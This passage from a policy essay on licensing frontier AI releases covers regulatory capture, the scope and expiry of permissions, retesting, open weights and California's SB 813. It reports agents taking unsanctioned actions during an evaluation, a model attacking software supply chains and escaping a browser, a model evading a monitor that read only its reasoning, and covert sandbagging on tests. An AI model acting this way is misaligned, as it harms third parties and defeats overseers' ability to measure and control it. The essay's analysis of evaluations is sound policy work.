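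### Capture, expertise, size and delay

Companies have a reason to influence a regulator with real power. They can hire its staff, supply most of its information and help write its standards, until the regulator sees the problem much as they do. Private auditors face more direct pressure if the developer chooses them, since a developer can switch to an auditor that passes more models. One remedy is for the regulator to assign auditors to companies and pay them from a fee charged to all developers, so that no developer could dismiss an auditor it disliked.

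Governments may also lack the expertise to judge a new model. The UK's AI Security Institute is good evidence that they can acquire it, since it tests leading models and has often found out more about them than their developers had published. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Governments would still have to pay enough to keep staff whom AI companies want to hire.

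NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised a different objection to an audit proposal of this kind, warning in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could endanger "trade secrets and private records". Drug companies have the same worry and still show the FDA their unpublished results. A law can punish an evaluator who leaks a secret, and a developer has less to fear from a government tester than from a private auditor that also works for its rivals.

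Licensing can favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and long reviews. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework addresses this by covering companies with very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. That protects small companies, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A start-up below both thresholds could produce a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the framework wouldn't cover it. It would be better to base coverage on what a model might be able to do, with cheap initial tests for small developers and a full review only for models that score high on them.

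Delaying the release of a useful model deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. If OpenAI keeps releasing models every eleven weeks, a 30-day review would take up about 39% of the time between releases. Much of the review could overlap with the company's own testing, though, and evaluators already inside the company could start before the model was finished. The loss from delay is also limited, unlike the loss from a catastrophe. A reviewer could approve a modest update to a model that has passed within days.

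### A power to block and a useless test

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any of this would help much. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that reviewing models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

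The authority to block a release doesn't make a bad test more informative. Suppose an inspector has the legal power to block releases by Alder, Birch and Cedar, but each company sends her only a score of 35, and she approves all three models. No model could fail Birch's test, so if Birch's model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before her approval, it still has about a 10% chance afterward. But the public now believes that a government official has found the model safe, so people may rely on it more than if they had only Birch's word.

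A more demanding inspector would ask when each company fixed its threshold, how it tested the model and how many times. She could ask for the computer logs and make Birch rerun the test on a version that doesn't refuse. Birch would have a strong reason to comply, because otherwise it couldn't sell the model. Drug companies give the FDA their failed trials for much the same reason. So authority can help bring about the other three conditions, but a published threshold or a careful test can't make an unwilling company stop.

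If the inspector finds that nobody can test for the danger that worries her, she shouldn't call a test adequate just because it is the best one available. She then has a harder choice. She can refuse every model that might have the capability, which would be close to the ban Westover and Sheffield might prefer, or she can approve models because of their safeguards and admit that she isn't relying on a passed evaluation.

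Her options also depend on what the law accepts as a reason to refuse. Under a licence that requires the developer to show its model is safe, she could turn Birch down simply because its test was poor. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that Birch's model posed a near-term catastrophic risk, and a useless test would give the department almost no evidence.

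## What the permission covers and when it ends

Suppose the inspector approves Cedar's release because the company fixed its threshold early, tested the model rigorously and disclosed every run, and the model scored 35 on the virus questions. Six months later, Cedar is selling a retrained version, along with an agent that can order laboratory supplies, and it still advertises the original pass.

The testers examined one version of the model, with certain tools, and asked whether it would help amateurs make a known virus. They learned nothing about later versions, state weapons programmes or cyberattacks. A permission based on the model passing their test should cover only that version, those tools, those users and that risk.

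The permission can extend beyond the exact conditions tested to uses that are plainly less dangerous, because every test is a sample and no two uses of a model are identical. If the testers gave the model web search and removed its refusals, the pass also covers the same model with refusals and without web search. It doesn't extend to stronger tools or more skilled users without further evidence.

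### Use inside the company

A company's staff use a model long before the public does, so a test just before release comes too late to justify those months of use. Staff may also have a version that doesn't refuse requests, more computing time and access to the company's own systems. A model that is safe to release may therefore not be safe to use internally.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff encrypted the saved model, monitored all its tool use and could stop its work. Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it, and OpenAI at first restricted its use as a coding agent. These conditions amount to a separate permission for internal use, which depends on how the model behaves and how well staff can control it.

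Testing a model is also a way of using it, and a passed evaluation can't license that use because testing begins before the model has passed anything. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The testers had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, as good elicitation often requires. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events identified involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Permission to run a test therefore has to depend on containment, which must be stronger when testers try harder to bring out dangerous skills.

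### A later checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Developers can keep training a model and use the newer checkpoint under the same name.

AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which couldn't open AISI's page to confirm the figures.

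Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time, given nine successes in twenty attempts overall. So these scores don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better, but they are a poor reason to assume it wasn't. If a company had set its threshold at 5 successes in 10, the first checkpoint would have stayed below it and passed, and the second would have failed.

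Mythos Preview had failed the industrial simulation, but Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos later completed it in about 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so. Anyone who had cited the earlier failure as proof that Mythos could not complete the simulation would have had to drop the claim.

A company shouldn't have to repeat every test after every small change. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to rely on the previous model's assessment for a modest update. That is reasonable if someone measures whether the update is modest. A larger change needs its own decision. OpenAI didn't treat its approval of GPT-6 Astra as covering GPT-6.1 Astra, which it tested and then shelved.

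### Better agent software

New software can make a model more dangerous without any change to the model, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo.

On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that never has to stop can get more time and more attempts than a test allows. OpenAI warns in the same card that its tests give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, and that longer runs or different agent software could reveal more capabilities.

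OpenAI can retest Astra before launching its own agent, but not before a customer builds one. If a company lets customers connect a model to their own software, its testers have to use software at least as good as those customers could build, and leave a margin for later improvements in that software. The permission should lapse when publicly available software is clearly better than what the testers used.

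### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once a company publishes them, it can't enforce an expiry date, so a pass has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Bowen and colleagues conclude that if tests of the model without safeguards find dangerous capabilities, publishing the weights is clearly unsafe, even if the model reliably refuses dangerous requests.

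*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would make passes of this kind routine. American developers want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, the institute would have them commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

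The institute makes a good case that withholding models has drawbacks. Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers. The institute also cites AISI's finding that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. An American model no stronger than one already available for download would give attackers little they don't have.

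However, that last argument only compares a model with its rivals, which doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. As with OpenAI's exception for competition, one reckless release could lower the standard for everyone. The institute wants American models strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish, and it admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. If the best Chinese open models become dangerous, no model can meet both, because any model that beats them in the relevant skills will be dangerous too.

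The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a developer loses its antitrust protection whenever it misses a publication date, everyone involved has a reason to want the model to pass. A better schedule would set the date when a developer submits a model for evaluation, and let the developer keep its protection if the model fails. Developers could also offer each model as a closed service for a year before publishing its weights. This would reveal some of what determined users can do with the model while the developer can still switch it off.

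### When a model has reached the threshold

Once a model has the dangerous capability, nobody can justify its release by saying that it can't do harm. In Transformer, METR's Lawrence Chan described the claim that replaces this as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". The company has to show that its safeguards will stop people from using the capability and the model from using it on its own.

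A capability test measures whether a model can do something when testers remove as many obstacles as possible. In a safeguard test, testers leave the obstacles in place and check whether a determined attacker can get past them. When the danger is that the model acts on its own, researchers use control evaluations, in which people look for ways the model could defeat its safeguards and test whether it can carry them out. Buck Shlegeris compares this to bank security, which has to work even if some of the tellers are dishonest.

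OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account monitoring, but the calculation shows why an average refusal rate isn't enough. OpenAI also ran a stricter test in which automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers, and Astra succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

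A passed capability evaluation usually becomes weaker evidence as people find better ways to use the model, whereas a single jailbreak shared online can defeat a safeguard overnight. A release that depends on safeguards therefore needs continuous monitoring and a team that can repair them quickly.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The releases of these two models in September 2026 each depended partly on safeguards and partly on a pass:

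| Model and risk | What the developer found | Basis for release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Critical | Safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High, below Critical | Safeguards at High, a pass at Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, AI self-improvement | Below High | A pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5, biological and chemical weapons | One threshold reached, the next not | Safeguards for the first, a pass for the next |

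OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, although a more favorable result was available. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, but OpenAI's own experts watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of the computer.

OpenAI then gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It gave the advanced features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access to defenders later. Tests of the public version's safeguards can't justify giving anyone the advanced features, so permission to release them depends on how well OpenAI checks the people who get them.

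In simulations with some of those safeguards off, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

That doesn't show the public version would do the same, because the classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring might stop it. But OpenAI also relied on Astra's good behaviour. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's test, however, Astra behaved worse than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* concludes that OpenAI's results don't establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment. OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card on 9 September.

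The monitoring also has weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught every successful attack. Merely telling Astra about the monitor substantially reduced the number of successful attacks that the monitor caught. A second monitor, which also saw Astra's actions, still caught every successful attack. These results are good evidence for the second monitor in this setting and a reason not to rely on the first.

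In biology, Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four High-level tests, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI therefore treated it as High and kept the safeguards for that level. The claim that it was below Critical depended on four other tests:

| What Astra had to predict | Best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells would package genetic material | 0.528 | 0.600 |
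| How mutations would change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses would enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolved together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

This is a real pass against published thresholds, and for three of the tests OpenAI also reported scores from a version that doesn't refuse. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and found three of them difficult to set. All four tests also concern biological design and prediction. Failing at one necessary step would stop a model that had to do the whole job alone. But the Critical level also covers helping an expert, who might supply the design skills Astra lacks and use Astra for something else.

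OpenAI's sandbagging tests also bear on this pass. When testers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests, but the possibility weakens the claims about what it can't do. It doesn't weaken the Critical cyber rating, because a model can't fake a working attack.

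Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also bases the case for release on both safeguards and limited capability. The model reached one threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so the case depends partly on safeguards that a jailbreak could weaken. It also depends on the finding that the model did not reach the next threshold, which better elicitation could overturn. If that finding were wrong, the harm could be especially serious if Anthropic had designed the safeguards to stop less capable attackers.

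### Permission, endorsement and immunity

Permission to release a model should work like a driving licence, which lets someone drive but doesn't mean they would be a good chauffeur or excuse them from paying for a crash. Passing a test for dangerous capabilities shouldn't count as an endorsement, because the test doesn't measure whether the model is a good choice for people's purposes. People harmed by the model should still be able to sue the company that released it.

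In early 2025, California considered combining permission with immunity through Senate Bill 813, which would have let private organisations certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill's author then agreed to a weaker rule, under which courts would presume the developer had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Legislators later removed that presumption too, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

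SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives developers very little protection. A state agency will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, but it has until 1 January 2028 to work out how. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law also states that it isn't a state endorsement of any model.

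A developer could therefore cite its audit as evidence of care, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result, so an injured person could presumably cite one with a bad result. An audit might also help a developer argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that they can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

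The best argument for stronger protection is that companies need a reward for volunteering to be audited. Without one, a careful company pays for an audit and creates a document that its opponents can use in court, while a careless company does neither. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the 2025 bill partly because it would give companies an incentive to meet current safety requirements. The law firm Pillsbury told developers that certification might become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage".

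The committee's analysis made a strong case against immunity. Once certified, a company would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and injured people would bear the losses. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys it anyway, a car using it kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also hoped to become a certifier.

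In American law, federal approval of a product sometimes blocks lawsuits over its safety. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over the device's safety. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved them.

The argument against immunity is stronger for AI because much of the evidence about a model arrives after release, and the developer, who often sees it first, should have every reason to act on it. A legislature that wants to reward audits could bring back the presumption of care for the model version and the harm that the auditors tested, and end it as soon as the developer learns of evidence against the passing result.

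### A permission with an end date

The 2025 bill had a better idea about scope than about immunity. It would have required certifiers to specify how long each certificate lasted and which updates needed a new one. For Cedar, a permission of that kind might read:

- **Scope:** Cedar may offer version 4.1 to the public, with web search and its own coding agent. The permission covers the risk that amateurs will use the model to make known viruses. It doesn't cover published weights or customers' own training of the model.
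- **Expiry:** The permission lasts six months.
- **Retesting:** Cedar must retest after further training that raises scores on a short screening test, before adding a tool or a new group of users, and whenever an outsider gets a substantially higher score from the same model.
- **Monitoring:** Cedar must look for attempts to get help with viruses, report serious cases and near misses within three days, and give the evaluator access to the records.
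- **Withdrawal:** The regulator may restrict or withdraw the model if it reaches the threshold on a retest, if Cedar can't repair a broken safeguard within a week, or if Cedar concealed a result.

The six-month period comes from Anthropic's 2025 rule for when a model needed a new assessment. The other periods are only examples, and a model with a dangerous capability would need shorter periods.

If permission is withdrawn, Cedar could remove only the new tool or return to the previous version, as long as that version still has a valid permission, rather than switch everything off. It should plan this before release, because customers may depend on the model for important work by the time permission is withdrawn. Practising the reversal beforehand would also make it much easier. In June 2026 Amodei argued that releases that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed",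 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

AISI published its result on supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI released Astra. Under a permission like Cedar's, OpenAI would have had to repeat the test with its safeguards on and report whether they stopped the attacks.

Developers can object that this much retesting is unworkable. OpenAI added two more models and an agent product to Astra's system card within four weeks of publishing it. If each had needed a 30-day review, the reviews would have overlapped and the company would almost always have been under review. California's legislators ran into the same problem with their auditing standards. They replaced a duty to review the standards every year with one to review them "regularly", so that the commission then in charge wouldn't be "in a constant state of review".

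The objection holds for full reviews, but most changes don't need one. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for an average run on its cyber tasks, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, and most of the work can be automated. OpenAI already checks new models against jailbreaks that worked on old ones. Developers could run cheap tests like these after every significant change, and repeat slow laboratory studies or expert reviews only when scores on the cheap tests jump or the permission is about to expire.

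Screening models with quick tests works only while those tests can still detect a jump in capability. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to assess High cyber capability because its models had become too good for them, and it is considering retiring two of its High-level biology tests for the same reason. A company without useful screening tests has to run the slow tests more often or change its models less frequently.
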